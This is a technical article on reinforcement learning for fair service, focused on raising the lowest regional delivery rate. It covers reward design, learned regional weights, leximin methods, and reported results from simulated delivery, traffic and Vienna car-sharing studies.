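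The change in the lowest rate with fixed denominators avoids these distortions. It gives the same total for every order in the table, and an acceptance counts as much late in the day as early. But when several regions tie for the lowest rate, it gives no reward until all of them have risen. If ten equal regions are level and one order is accepted from each, the lowest rate rises only at the tenth acceptance, which receives the whole reward. For each of the first nine, the fairness part of the reward is the same whether the order is accepted or refused.

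A planner who wants steady rates can make the reward after each decision the lowest rate itself, instead of the change in that rate. Alamdari and colleagues use step rewards of this kind for anytime fairness. In the small example, the lowest counts under ABAB are 0, 1, 1 and 2, for a total of 4, and BABA has the same total. AABB and BBAA both total 3. This reward still favors level service, but swapping the regions' names no longer changes the total.

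### Hints that cancel out by evening

A planner can also keep the exact objective and spread its rewards more evenly over the day. Researchers call this reward shaping. The planner assigns every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds to each step reward

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that such additions leave the best policies unchanged. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why: the additions telescope, so from a given starting state they contribute the same constant to every policy's total.

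If the process ends, the potential must also be zero in every final state, according to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026). *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step normally subtracts the potential added by the step before, but no step follows the last one, so any potential left over biases the total reward.

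The change in the lowest rate looks like a shaping reward, with the lowest rate as the potential and $\gamma=1$. It does not meet the condition for shaping, however, because the potential at the end of the day is the final lowest rate, which is the max-min planner's objective, rather than zero. Setting that potential to zero would subtract the final lowest rate from the reward, and the dispatcher would again have reason only to maximise total service. Shaping therefore cannot introduce a concern for fairness, but it can make an existing reward for fairness easier to learn from.

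For two equal regions, the potential could be a quarter of the difference between their numbers of accepted requests. The program would add each change in this potential to the exact reward for a rise in the lowest rate, measured in requests. An acceptance in a region that is behind then earns 1 − ¼ = ¾, and any other acceptance, including the first one after a tie, earns ¼. At the end of the day, the program subtracts a quarter of any remaining difference. All four orders in the table still earn 2, and a day with three acceptances in A and none in B earns ¾ − ¾ = 0, which matches the lowest count. Every acceptance now gives the network some feedback, though only training could show how much this helps.

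The worst-region bonus does not have the potential form, so it has no such guarantee. The *Unified Framework* paper adds that, apart from rescaling the reward, no other change based on single transitions can preserve the best policies in every problem. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses outside this form can favour longer episodes. The dispatcher can't prolong a delivery day, which ends at a fixed hour, but it can collect more bonuses by changing the order of acceptances.

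The bonus may still be usable early in training. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a method called Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping, which gradually reduces the added rewards to zero by the end of training. A dispatcher could start with the worst-region bonus, which gives frequent feedback, and finish with the exact change in the lowest rate. The same paper reports later work showing that an apparently easier method, which was meant to convert any bonus into a potential, can change the best policy.

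These guarantees concern which policy is best, but a neural network may still fail to learn that policy. The *Unified Framework* paper cautions that some classic results about how shaping affects learning hold for methods that store a separate value for every state and may not carry over to neural networks.

### Sharing the credit and fading the past

More recent research on fair allocation still uses the change in fairness as the reward for each step but tries to make it easier to learn. *DECAF* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) studies problems in which each agent estimates the value of its own possible actions and a central program chooses the best feasible combination. Every agent receives a share of the change in overall fairness. Kumar and Yeoh call the minimum "a hard objective to learn" because it changes only when the worst-off agent gains.

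To fix this, they divide the reward unequally. When the minimum rises, the agents that were at the minimum and gained get a larger share than the rest. Suppose two agents hold 0 and 1 units and the first receives one more. The minimum rises by 1, and the first agent gets five sixths of the reward while the second gets one sixth. Unlike the worst-region bonus, these shares always add up to the true change. But all agents still get nothing when the minimum stays the same.

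*DECAF* also addresses the problem of large early changes and tiny late ones. At each step, past allocations lose some of their weight, usually 0.5%, so that recent decisions continue to matter. Training episodes begin with small random holdings rather than zeros. Otherwise, some measures of equality would rate giving nobody anything as perfectly fair, and the first allocation would seem to reduce fairness.

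The published results give only indirect evidence of how well this approach works for max-min objectives, because the table covers models trained to reduce the variance between agents. In one task, four agents share a job for 100 steps, and the job must stand empty for a step whenever it changes hands. The agent with the least time held the job for about 22 or 23 steps on average, depending on the version of *DECAF*, compared with at most 11 under two earlier learning methods, FEN and SOTO. The job was in use for about 96 steps in total. In another task, a biased decision-maker gives one item per step to one of five agents, and *DECAF* had no clear advantage. Its lowest share was between 0.12 and 0.16, compared with 0.15 for the earlier methods. Kumar and Yeoh also trained models directly on the minimum and report that these often offered better trade-offs between fairness and total utility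 than the earlier methods.

Their paper on past-discounting examines the fading record more closely. In an ordinary running average, the $t$-th observation has a weight of $1/t$, which shrinks towards zero. If all earlier observations lose a fraction $1-\gamma_p$ of their weight at each step, the newest one always has a weight of at least $1-\gamma_p$. With $\gamma_p=0.99$, this minimum is 1%, and an observation loses half its weight in 69 steps. A dispatcher could apply the same fading to both the accepted orders and the requests in each region.

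Kumar and Yeoh tested this on a planner that gives two items to ten people at every step. Two of the people always value the items highly, so maximising the total benefit would mean repeatedly favouring them. The reward at each step gave 90% of the weight to the change in fairness and 10% to total benefit, with fairness measured by either the minimum or the product of everyone's accumulated benefits. They trained each version ten times, for a million steps each time, with episodes of 100 to 10,000 steps.

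A planner with a complete record learned to be fair in episodes of up to 500 steps, but in episodes of 10,000 steps it did no better than a planner with no memory. Kumar and Yeoh attribute this to accumulated benefits that grow without limit, so the network keeps receiving values it has rarely been given before. Planners with a fading record learned at every length. The minimum objective required a longer memory than the product objective ($\gamma_p=0.99$ compared with 0.9) because the minimum gives rewards less often.

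A delivery day of about 500 requests is at the edge of the range in which the complete record worked, and the dispatcher's counts return to zero every morning. Fading would matter more for a service that pools its rates over months. Fading also changes what the planner maximises. With $\gamma_p=0.99$ and 500 evenly spread requests, the first half of the day carries only about 7.5% of the weight in the evening's rates, so a region that the vans neglected all morning could look well served. With $\gamma_p=0.999$, the first half carries 44%, much closer to the 50% it would have in an ordinary daily rate.

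### Learning more from each decision

Alamdari and colleagues keep the reward unchanged and get more training examples from each step. Their algorithm, FairQCM, calculates what the reward would have been if the record of past allocations had been different. For example, suppose the dispatcher accepts a suburban order at 2 pm, when eight of the suburb's ten orders have been accepted. The van's route would have changed in the same way if only one had been accepted. The program can therefore add a second training example with that record and recalculate the reward, without simulating another day.

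They tested the algorithm on a shop that bakes one doughnut at each step for five customers, who are at the counter only some of the time. A doughnut assigned to an absent customer is wasted. FairQCM reached higher fairness scores than the same kind of learner with a complete record but no invented examples, and than a network that had to learn what to remember. It also did best in a simulation of bank loans to two groups. The doughnut test measured fairness by the product of the customers' doughnut counts and the loan test by the gap between the groups' loans, so neither tested the minimum. But the method suits the dispatcher's problem well, because the regional counts affect the reward but not how the vans move.

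Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation*, avoid retraining. Their method, GIFF, starts with a network trained only for total benefit. At each decision, it estimates how much each possible action would improve fairness if nobody else's position changed, and adds that gain to the action's original value. A correction lowers the action's value when giving the same resource to someone else would improve fairness more. Planners can change the weight on fairness from one day to the next, whereas Chen and colleagues had to train a separate network for each value of $\lambda$.

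Kumar and Yeoh proved that when estimates are accurate and no one loses, the separate gains never add up to more than the true improvement. This holds for the minimum, but their sum can be a useless estimate when regions are tied. If two regions share the lowest rate and each is about to receive a delivery, GIFF counts a gain of zero because neither delivery alone would raise the lowest rate, although the two together would.

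One of the tests, which comes close to regional service, simulated 1,000 shared taxis in Manhattan between 8 am and noon and compared service rates across pairs of origin and destination neighbourhoods. GIFF gave a better trade-off between equal rates and total service than the basic version of an earlier method designed for taxis. When both methods ignored negative fairness incentives, they performed about equally well for passengers. The objective was again to lower the variance between rates, which can fall when the best-served pairs lose trips and the worst-served gain none.

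## Learning which regions to weight

Rewarding each step for raising the lowest regional rate optimizes for the expected worst rate, which is the average of each day's lowest rate. A planner may instead care about the worst expected rate, which is the lowest of the regions' average rates, and no fixed step reward adds up to that quantity.

Suppose the vans serve only region A on dry days and only region B on wet days, and the two kinds of day are equally common. Each region's rate averages 0.5, but the lowest rate is 0 every day. Whether it is acceptable to neglect B on a dry day depends on what the vans do on wet days. Ordinary reinforcement learning cannot account for this because it values an action by its immediate reward plus the rewards expected later the same day.

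Regional weights avoid this problem. The planner gives each region $j$ a weight $w_j$, with all weights summing to 1, and sets the reward for accepting an order there to $w_j/n_j$, where $n_j$ is the region's expected number of requests. If $V_j(\pi)$ is the region's expected number of accepted orders under policy $\pi$, divided by $n_j$, then the expected total reward for a day is $\sum_j w_j V_j(\pi)$. Standard methods can maximise this weighted return because it is a sum over steps. The dispatcher doesn't need running counts for each region, since accepting an order in a region earns the same reward whatever happened earlier. The planner still has to find the right weights.

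### The best worst rate as a weighted return

Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the right weights are those that make the best weighted return as small as possible:

$$\max_\pi \min_j V_j(\pi)\;=\;\min_w \max_\pi \sum_j w_j V_j(\pi).$$

Half of this is easy to show, namely that the right-hand side cannot be smaller than the left. A weighted average of the regional rates is never below the lowest rate, so under any weights the max-min policy's weighted return is at least its lowest rate. The best policy for those weights does at least as well.

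Equality holds because a planner can mix policies. We can describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. These frequencies satisfy linear balance equations, because a process must enter a state as often as it occupies it. Each region's return is also linear in these frequencies, so the max-min problem is a linear programme. Its dual, a second linear programme with the same optimal value, has the weights among its unknowns.

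In the city with 100 van-hours and 60 requests in each region, a near request takes one hour and a far request takes three. Maximin gives both regions a service rate of 0.417.

| Weight on far region | Best use of the vans | Near rate | Far rate | Weighted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Near requests first | 1 | 0.222 | 0.611 |
| 0.70 | Near requests first | 1 | 0.222 | 0.456 |
| 0.75 | Any split that uses all the hours | 0 to 1 | 0.556 to 0.222 | 0.417 |
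| 0.80 | Far requests first | 0 | 0.556 | 0.444 |
| 1.00 | Far requests first | 0 | 0.556 | 0.556 |

The smallest value in the last column is the maximin rate. Park and colleagues also proved that the best weighted return is a convex function of the weights, so a downhill search cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is not the global one.

### Weights as prices

The best weights are 0.75 for the far region and 0.25 for the near one. This three-to-one ratio matches the van-hours needed to raise each region's service rate by one percentage point, which are 1.8 for the far region and 0.6 for the near one. A high weight therefore doesn't mean that a region's residents need deliveries more, only that bringing the region up to the common rate takes more van-hours per point.

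A region whose rate ends up above the lowest has a weight of zero. In the earlier example of a mountain hamlet whose rate cannot exceed 0.2, the hamlet has all the weight, so the dispatcher gains no weighted return from serving anyone else.

### Adjusting the weights

A simple way to find the weights is to start with equal ones, train a policy, measure the regional rates and shift weight towards the regions that did badly. The exponential rule with step size $\eta$ is

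$$w_j^{\text{new}}=\frac{w_j\,e^{-\eta V_j}}{\sum_i w_i\,e^{-\eta V_i}}.$$

Suppose two regions have rates of 0.3 and 0.6, weights of 0.5 each and a step size of 1. Multiplying the weights by $e^{-0.3}=0.741$ and $e^{-0.6}=0.549$ gives 0.370 and 0.274. Dividing by their sum gives new weights of about 0.57 and 0.43.

In the van-hours example, the weights never settle under this rule. If the planner uses the best policy for the current weights in each round, the far region's weight goes from 0.50 to 0.69, 0.83, 0.73, 0.86 and 0.77. The vans serve the near region first when this weight is below 0.75 and serve only the far region when it is above. No single round produces equal rates, but over many rounds the near region comes first about 42% of the time, and both regions' rates average 0.417. A planner could save all the policies and draw one at random each morning, but this would require storing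 many neural networks, and most days would still be very unequal.

### When the right weights give the wrong policy

Even a planner who knows the exact weights may choose a bad policy. Park and colleagues give an example in which one situation keeps recurring and three possible actions give two parties payoffs of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). The best weights are one half each. Under them the first two actions are worth 1.5 and the third is worth 1, so a program that picks the action with the highest value may always choose the first, leaving the second party with nothing. Mixing the first two actions evenly gives each party 1.5 on average, which is the max-min solution, but its weighted value is the same as that of always choosing either one.

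The mixture leaves one party with 0 on each occasion, as the coin flip between two regions does. A planner who judges each occasion separately should choose the third action, which guarantees both parties 1, even though the weighted return rules it out.

Park and colleagues resolve the tie by adding a term for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices. The same term goes into every party's return, so it favours none of them. With coefficient $\tau$, the best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q/\tau}$, where $Q$ is the action's weighted long-run value. Actions with equal values then get equal probabilities. In the example, the first two actions each have probability

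$$\frac{1}{2+e^{-1/(2\tau)}},$$

which approaches one half as $\tau$ shrinks.

A small $\tau$ keeps the policy close to the max-min solution but makes it very sensitive to errors in the weights. The next table shows the action probabilities that the formula gives for the correct weights and for slightly wrong ones.

| $\tau$ | Payoff to each party, weights 0.50 and 0.50 | Payoff to the worse-off party, weights 0.55 and 0.45 |
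|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.38 | 1.21 |
| 0.1 | 1.50 | 0.14 |

With $\tau=0.1$, the wrong weights lead the program to choose the first action 95% of the time. A planner with rough estimates may therefore do better with a larger $\tau$, although the program will then sometimes choose the inferior third action.

### Tests in a maze and at a crossroads

Park and colleagues find the weights by making about 20 copies of the neural network and training each briefly with slightly different weights. They then fit a straight line to the results to see which change in the weights lowers the best weighted return. They tested the method on a maze with two exits, with one item of one type near the first exit and three items of another type near the second.

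Their program collected on average 0.96 of the single item and 2.88 of the three. A network trained on the average of the two rewards collected 0.76 and 2.56, and one trained on the expected worst return collected 0.64 and 0.60. A single route could collect everything, so fairness required no sacrifice and the test mainly compares how well the methods learn. The network trained on the expected worst return learned slowly because it got no useful feedback until it found both types, which rarely happened early in training.

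The second test, a simulated crossroads, involved a real conflict. More cars came from the north and south than from the east and west, and each road's return was negative and proportional to its cars' total waiting time. The lowest return was −1,455 with learned weights, −1,837 for the network trained on the expected worst return and −2,397 for the one trained on the average. The learned weights were 0.43 for the north, 0.30 for the south, 0.15 for the east and 0.12 for the west. When Park and colleagues fixed the weights at one quarter each, the gap between the busy and quiet roads widened again.

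Total waiting is a count, not a rate, so the test did not necessarily protect the drivers who waited longest.

### A game against the weights

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion* (Byeon, Park and colleagues, 2025) treats the problem as a game in which a learner chooses the policy to raise the weighted return and an adversary chooses the weights to lower it. The idea goes back at least to 2014, when *Fairness in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision-Making* used a zero-sum game to maximise the worst agent's performance.

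What Byeon and colleagues add is a second entropy term, with coefficient $\tau_w$, that rewards the adversary for spreading the weights. The exponential rule becomes

$$w_j^{\text{new}}\;\propto\; w_j^{\,\beta}\,e^{-\eta\beta V_j},\qquad \beta=\frac{1}{1+\eta\tau_w}.$$

Because $\beta$ is below 1, old differences between the weights fade. If the rates stayed at 0.3 and 0.6, the original rule would eventually put all the weight on the first region, but with $\tau_w=0.5$ that region's weight would level off at about 0.65.

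The policy and the weights can then both converge instead of cycling, but the rates are no longer exactly equal. In the van-hours example, the far region still needs three times the near region's weight, and the adversary chooses that ratio only if the near rate exceeds the far rate by $\tau_w\ln 3$. With $\tau_w=0.1$ and no entropy term for the policy, the rates are 0.499 and 0.389 instead of 0.417 each. With $\tau_w=0.01$, the far rate is 0.414. Byeon and colleagues proved that, in general, the loss from the two entropy terms is at most proportional to their coefficients.

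They also proved that the latest policy and weights converge, so a planner does not need to average over earlier rounds. If every estimated return is within $\delta$ of its true value, the final error is at most a constant times $\delta/\epsilon^2$. A smaller $\epsilon$ means smaller steps, which need more accurate estimates to keep the same guarantee. For a given $\epsilon$, halving the final error takes roughly four times as many simulated samples. These results apply when a program stores a separate value for every state and action, so they do not cover the neural networks used in the experiments.

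Those experiments again used traffic lights. The table shows the discounted total waiting time on the worst road or lane, averaged over five training runs (lower is better).

| Training method | Base case, 4 roads | Asymmetric traffic, 4 roads | Asymmetric traffic, 16 lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all rewards | 2,774 | 4,245 | 27,499 |
| Expected worst return | 1,838 | 3,053 | 17,792 |
| All weight on the current worst | 1,731 | 3,501 | 21,663 |
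| Park and colleagues | 1,681 | 3,510 | 23,663 |
| Byeon and colleagues, fixed entropy term | 1,387 | 2,732 | 17,334 |
| Byeon and colleagues, adaptive term | 1,160 | 2,696 | 15,043 |

Putting all the weight on the current worst road is a special case of the new method, without the entropy term for the weights or the limit on how fast they change. Adding both cut the worst waiting time by 20% to 22% in all three cases, which is good evidence that smoother weights help. The earlier method by Park and colleagues targets the worst expected return directly, with an exact formula, but it trained poorly and did worse than training on the expected worst return in both asymmetric cases.

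The new method also takes less computation. In the base case, it trained in 111 minutes, compared with 346 for the method with 20 copies, and each update of the weights involved about 14,000 network parameters instead of 274,000.

### Priorities set by hand

A planner can also choose regional priorities by judgement. In their delivery simulations, Chen and colleagues set the reward for an accepted order at 1 in the better-served region and at 1.25, 1.5, 1.75 or 2 in the other. In the city with a sparse region, some of these priorities beat the worst-region bonus. With five vans and a priority of 1.5, the policy served more customers overall than the bonus did and had a higher service rate in the worst-served region. In the city where one region is farther from the depot, the bonus did significantly better.

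These priorities are equivalent to regional weights. With 100 and 400 expected requests, a priority of 1.5 for the sparse region corresponds to a weight of 0.27 on its rate, compared with 0.20 when the planner maximises total service. With 250 requests in each region, priorities of 1.25 to 2 correspond to weights of 0.56 to 0.67. The approach may have failed in the second city because the right weight was higher, as it is in the van-hours example, or because a single fixed weight can select a policy at one extreme of a tied set.

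Chen and colleagues point out that the planner had to know beforehand which region would be underserved and then tune the priority. Tuning soon becomes impractical as regions are added, since with ten regions, fixing one priority at 1 and trying four values for each of the others gives 262,144 combinations to train. Learned weights avoid both difficulties because the update raises the weight of whichever region is behind. But the traffic tests do not show how learned weights would compare with the worst-region bonus in a delivery service.

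### Weights that respond to past service

Weights can also change while the service runs. Harada, Ito and Sumita (2025), in *Bandit Max-Min Fair Allocation*, studied a company that rents items such as clothes or watches to subscribers and learns how much someone values an item only after lending it to them. The company aims to maximise the lowest total value that any subscriber receives over $T$ rounds.

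In each round, their algorithm estimates how much each subscriber values each item and adds an allowance for uncertainty, so that it keeps testing combinations it has rarely tried. It multiplies this sum by a weight that shrinks exponentially with the value the subscriber has already received, then lends the item to the subscriber with the highest score. A subscriber who received little value while the company was still learning therefore gets priority later.

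Adding up each round's lowest value would not create this priority, just as a dispatcher with one van had no reason to alternate between two regions when the objective was the expected worst daily rate.

Harada and colleagues compare their algorithm with a planner who knows every average value and may vary the allocation between rounds. Apart from logarithmic factors, the algorithm's shortfall over $T$ rounds grows in proportion to $\sqrt T$, and they proved that no algorithm can avoid growth of that order. The average shortfall per round therefore falls to roughly a tenth with a hundred times as many rounds. The model suits rentals better than deliveries, because every item comes back before the next round, while a van sent to a distant suburb is not available for the next order.

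### Raising the second-lowest rate

When one region, such as the hamlet, gets all the weight, leximin learning can still protect the others. It raises service rates in stages and keeps each minimum it reaches as a floor for the later stages.

*Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (Hartman, Aumann and colleagues, 2024) shows how to find a leximin solution using only a solver for weighted sums. The procedure first maximises the lowest expected result, then the sum of the two lowest, then the sum of the three lowest, and so on, while keeping every earlier sum at or above the level already reached. In the example where the leximin rates are 0.4, 0.933 and 0.933, the floors after two stages are 0.4 for the lowest rate and 1.333 for the sum of the two lowest.

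The output is a lottery over complete solutions, so it is fair in expectation but not necessarily on any given day. For a dispatcher, the solver could be any program that trains a policy for given weights, and the dispatcher would use the lottery to draw one of the trained policies each morning. This could take a lot of training because the procedure calls the solver many times.

An imperfect solver weakens the guarantee. If it always reaches at least 90% of the best weighted sum, the lottery is at least as good, in the leximin order, as giving every region 90% of its optimal rate. In the example, these rates are 0.36, 0.84 and 0.84. But rates of 0.37 in all three regions also meet the guarantee, because leximin compares the lowest rates first and 0.37 is higher than 0.36. A small error in the lowest rate can therefore remove all protection for the other regions.

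Simulation errors can also leave the next stage without a solution. Suppose the highest achievable floor is 0.40 but a lucky set of simulated days gives an estimate of 0.41. No policy can meet a floor of 0.41. A planner can leave a margin by setting the floor at 0.39, but in the same example, raising the other two regions as far as possible would then take them from 0.933 to 0.943 and reduce the worst-off region's rate to 0.39. With many regions, the planner needs a margin at every stage.

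### When recipients are interchangeable

Learning weights is unnecessary if all recipients are alike. Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026), in *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, study systems in which many participants share a limited resource. Given a central platform's conditions and decisions, the participants otherwise change state independently. In their taxi example, the participants are drivers, and the platform sets prices and tracks waiting customers.

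They proved that when the participants have identical dynamics and rewards, a planner can maximise the average return and still get the fairest result, provided that the policy does not depend on who is who. This is because the planner can take any policy and shuffle the participants' names before the first step. If the policy gave two drivers expected returns of 0.9 and 0.3, each now expects 0.6. The lowest expected return now equals the average, which is the highest it can be. The result covers max-min and many other measures of fairness, and it allows the platform to have a separate reward.

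Interchangeable participants also make the problem much smaller, because the planner only has to know how many are in each state. Ten participants with three possible states have 59,049 joint states but only 66 sets of counts. *Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2024) had already used such counts to train neural networks, for a family of objectives that gives the most weight to the worst-off participants. Tu and colleagues extend the approach to systems with a central platform. The network sets how many participants should take each action, and then those participants are chosen at random. They tested it on machine replacement and on taxi pricing and dispatch with New York data, and report significantly better trade-offs between fairness and efficiency than the benchmark methods.

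The result does not apply to a near and a far region, because the drive to the far one is longer and the two are therefore not interchangeable.

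## What experiments have measured

When regions are not interchangeable, theory can put a bound on the total service lost under a max-min objective, but finding the actual loss in a particular city takes an experiment. The most detailed measurements for regional service rates come from the delivery simulations of Chen and colleagues, first released in 2021 and published in a journal in 2023.

### Two cities and two fleets

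Both of the study's simulated cities have about 500 orders a day, and the vans must be back at the depot by 4 pm. In the distance city, the depot is at the centre of one of two equally busy regions. In the density city, it is midway between a sparse region and a dense one.

Chen and colleagues tested fleets of three and five vans in both cities. For each of the four settings, they trained networks with nine fairness weights from 0 to 1, using 1,500 simulated days, then ran the policies on 500 test days. The table compares the policy that maximises only total service (λ = 0) with the one that gives half the weight to the lowest rate (λ = 0.5).

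| City and fleet | Served per day, λ = 0 | Served per day, λ = 0.5 | Loss | Lowest rate, λ = 0 | Lowest rate, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, 3 vans | 231.8 | 219.6 | 5.3% | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Distance, 5 vans | 342.9 | 341.1 | 0.5% | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Density, 3 vans | 248.5 | 233.1 | 6.2% | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| Density, 5 vans | 369.8 | 348.3 | 5.8% | 0.59 | 0.66 |

The fair policy left little room to raise the lowest regional rate, for which the total rate of the total-maximising policy is an approximate ceiling. In the density city with three vans, that ceiling was 0.497 and the lowest rate under the fair policy was 0.46. The gap was at most 0.04 in three settings and at most 0.08 in the density city with five vans.

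These figures are each region's average rate over the test days, so the lowest figure is the minimum of the expected rates. The stated objective was the expected value of the minimum rate, which is lower. With average rates of 0.46 and 0.47, chance alone would reduce the expected minimum to about 0.44 if the dispatcher accepted each order independently of the others.

### Why the cost varies

The reduction in total service depends on how many deliveries the better-served region loses for each one the other region gains. The regional rates allow a rough calculation.

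| City and fleet | Gained in the worse-served region | Lost in the other region | Lost per delivery gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, 3 vans | 40 | 53 | 1.3 |
| Distance, 5 vans | 13 | 13 | about 1 |
| Density, 3 vans | 41 | 60 | 1.5 |
| Density, 5 vans | 7 | 28 | 4 |

Shared trips probably explain much of this pattern. With three vans, the total-maximising dispatcher accepts only about five sparse orders a day, while the fair one accepts 46, which is enough to fill several rounds. With five vans, the total-maximising dispatcher already accepts 59 sparse orders, presumably the easiest to combine. The next seven are harder to fit in, and accepting each one means about four fewer deliveries elsewhere.

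In the distance city, the far region has as many customers as the near one, so a van that makes the long drive can usually serve several customers there. With five vans, the fleet also has enough time for most far orders, and fairness barely reduces total service.

In the density city with five vans, a hand-set priority did better than the trained policy on both measures, so part of the 5.8% loss there comes from imperfect training. The losses in the first table are therefore specific to one trained policy, and a better policy could have smaller losses.

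Putting more than half the weight on fairness did not help much. On average across the four settings, the lowest rate rose and the total fell steadily as λ increased to 0.5. Above 0.5, both fluctuated, and the total tended to fall further. The lowest rate was already close to the total rate, so it had little room to rise. The step reward also becomes less useful at high weights, because at λ = 1 the dispatcher gets no reward for accepting an order from the region that is ahead, even when a van has time to spare.

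### Simple rules that waste van time

Chen and colleagues compared their networks with two simpler ways to protect the worse-served region. One caps every region's service rate. For the first half hour, the dispatcher accepts every order that a van can deliver on time. After that, it refuses all orders from any region whose rate so far has reached the cap, and still accepts every feasible order from the others. Chen and colleagues raised the cap gradually until the lowest regional rate stopped improving.

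The second rule reserves some vans for the region at risk and the rest for the other region. The table shows the best cap and the number of reserved vans that made the lowest regional service rate as high as possible.

| City and fleet | Served with cap | Lowest rate with cap | Served with reserved vans | Lowest rate with reserved vans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, 3 vans | 121.5 | 0.24 | 110.1 | 0.15 |
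| Distance, 5 vans | 202.7 | 0.40 | 164.8 | 0.30 |
| Density, 3 vans | 140.3 | 0.28 | 126.8 | 0.15 |
| Density, 5 vans | 234.5 | 0.47 | 179.9 | 0.30 |

In every setting, the trained fair policy served between 49% and 81% more customers than the cap, and its lowest regional service rate was much higher. Even the policy trained only for total service had a higher lowest rate than either rule in three of the four settings. The exception was the density city with three vans, where it served almost no customers in the sparse region.

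The cap wastes van time in two ways. The dispatcher refuses even a customer beside a planned route if the region has reached the cap, and accepts even a lone customer at the far edge of a region that is still below it. Three vans working eight hours have a total of 1,440 minutes, which in the distance city works out to 11.9 minutes per delivery under the cap and 6.6 under the trained fair policy.

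Reserving vans causes a different kind of waste, because a reserved van with time to spare cannot take a nearby order from another region. But the published figures for this rule are hard to reconcile. Two vans reserved for the sparse region served 70% of its requests in the fleet of three and 30% in the fleet of five, although the number of other vans should not affect this share. The evidence against the cap is therefore stronger than the evidence against reserving vans.

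Neither simple rule plans ahead, while both trained policies do. The comparison therefore measures the effect of planning more than the effect of fairness. It does not show that a cap would do badly if the dispatcher chose carefully among the orders below it.

### Moving the depot

A company can also make service fairer by choosing a different depot site. Chen and colleagues simulated three vans in the density city and tried five depot positions along a line from the sparse region to the dense one. At every position, the lowest regional service rate was higher under the fair policy than under the total-maximising policy.

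Without the fair policy, a company would have to put its depot in the sparse region to serve that region well. This greatly reduces total service, because the vans must drive farther to reach the dense region, which has four fifths of the customers. With the fair policy, total service rose as the depot moved towards the dense region and fell slightly only at the last position, farthest from the sparse customers. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend a site close to the dense region and a dispatcher that protects the sparse one.

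### A year in which customers react

Fairness might pay for itself if poorly served customers leave. To test this, Chen and colleagues simulated a year in the distance city with five vans, using the networks they had already trained. At the end of every month, each region's expected number of daily requests changes according to

$$n_j^{\text{new}} = n_j + n_j\,(r_j - e),$$

where $r_j$ is the region's service rate over the month and $e$ is the rate customers expect. If customers expect 70% and get 61%, a region with 250 daily requests makes 227.5 the next month. The table shows the first monthly change that the rule produces under each policy.

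| Expected rate | Far region, λ = 0 | Near region, λ = 0 | Far region, λ = 0.5 | Near region, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +1% | +16% | +6% | +11% |
| 65% | −4% | +11% | +1% | +6% |
| 70% | −9% | +6% | −4% | +1% |
| 75% | −14% | +1% | −9% | −4% |
| 80% | −19% | −4% | −14% | −9% |

By the last month, the fair policy served more customers a day than the total-maximising policy when customers expected a service rate of 70% or higher, and fewer when they expected a lower rate. A sentence in the appendix lists 70% among the rates at which the total-maximising policy served more, which contradicts the main results. At 70%, the fair policy's deliveries stayed roughly constant over the year, while the total-maximising policy lost customers in the far region and its total fell below the fair policy's. At 75% and 80%, both policies lost business.

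The assumed rule gives surprisingly little support to the idea that unequal service drives customers away. Adding up the changes in all regions gives

$$\sum_j n_j(r_j-e)=\text{requests met}-e\times\text{requests made}.$$

Total demand depends only on how many requests the vans meet, not on how evenly they meet them. At an expected rate of 70%, daily requests fall by about seven in the first month under the total-maximising policy and by about nine under the fair policy.

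The fair policy's later lead must therefore come from how the dispatchers respond to changes in demand. The total-maximising policy made fewer deliveries when demand shifted towards the near region, even though that shift should make deliveries easier. One possible reason is that its network was trained on days with equal demand in both regions and did not adapt. Another is that the remaining far customers had fewer neighbours to share a trip with. A real company would probably retrain its dispatcher, which might remove some of the fair policy's advantage.

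The choice of setting also helps the fair policy, because its initial loss in total service was smallest there, at 0.5%. In the density city with five vans, it would start 21.5 deliveries a day behind. But the rule may understate the value of fairness. If bad service drives customers away faster than good service attracts them, two regions of equal size will keep more customers in total when their service rates are equal.

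The abstract of the 2021 preprint included the long-run result. The abstract of the journal version by Chen and colleagues omits it and reports that the method performs efficiently across districts of differing wealth. A more direct test would train the dispatcher for long-run demand from the start. *To Start Up a Start-Up* (2025) sets such an objective for same-day delivery, which is to maximise the expected number of services over a horizon such as two years. It notes that most earlier work maximises a daily measure.

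### Car-sharing in Vienna

The closest later comparison is the 2026 study of electric car-sharing by Zhou and colleagues. It also measures the lowest service rate, but for low-energy and high-energy trips instead of regions. The planner chooses stations, chargers and cars within a budget, then decides which trips to serve. The main tests use four weeks of trip requests from Vienna, with 520 to 538 requests a week.

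Designs that maximised revenue had a lowest group rate of 0.62 to 0.66. In three of the weeks, the planner could raise it to between 0.73 and 0.77 for roughly 3% to 5.5% of revenue. In the fourth week, raising it from 0.62 to 0.69 cost about 14% of revenue. The number of trips served hardly changed, with 376 to 384 a week under the revenue-maximising designs and 363 to 394 under the designs that best protected the worse-served group. Revenue fell mostly because the trips served were less profitable.

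Zhou and colleagues also tried to make the two groups' rates equal. Narrowing the gap from 0.19–0.29 to 0.09–0.14 cost at most about 1% of revenue. Closing it completely cost far more, and weekly trips fell to 273–313. These designs often had fewer stations and chargers as well, so the planner reached equality mainly by turning away profitable trips, which a max-min planner has no reason to do.

In separate tests with invented combinations of Vienna trips, fairness caused the largest loss when the planner had only 40% of the baseline budget, and the differences between the objectives shrank as the budget grew. The delivery results followed the same pattern in the distance city, where two more vans cut the loss from 5.3% to 0.5%, but hardly followed it in the density city.

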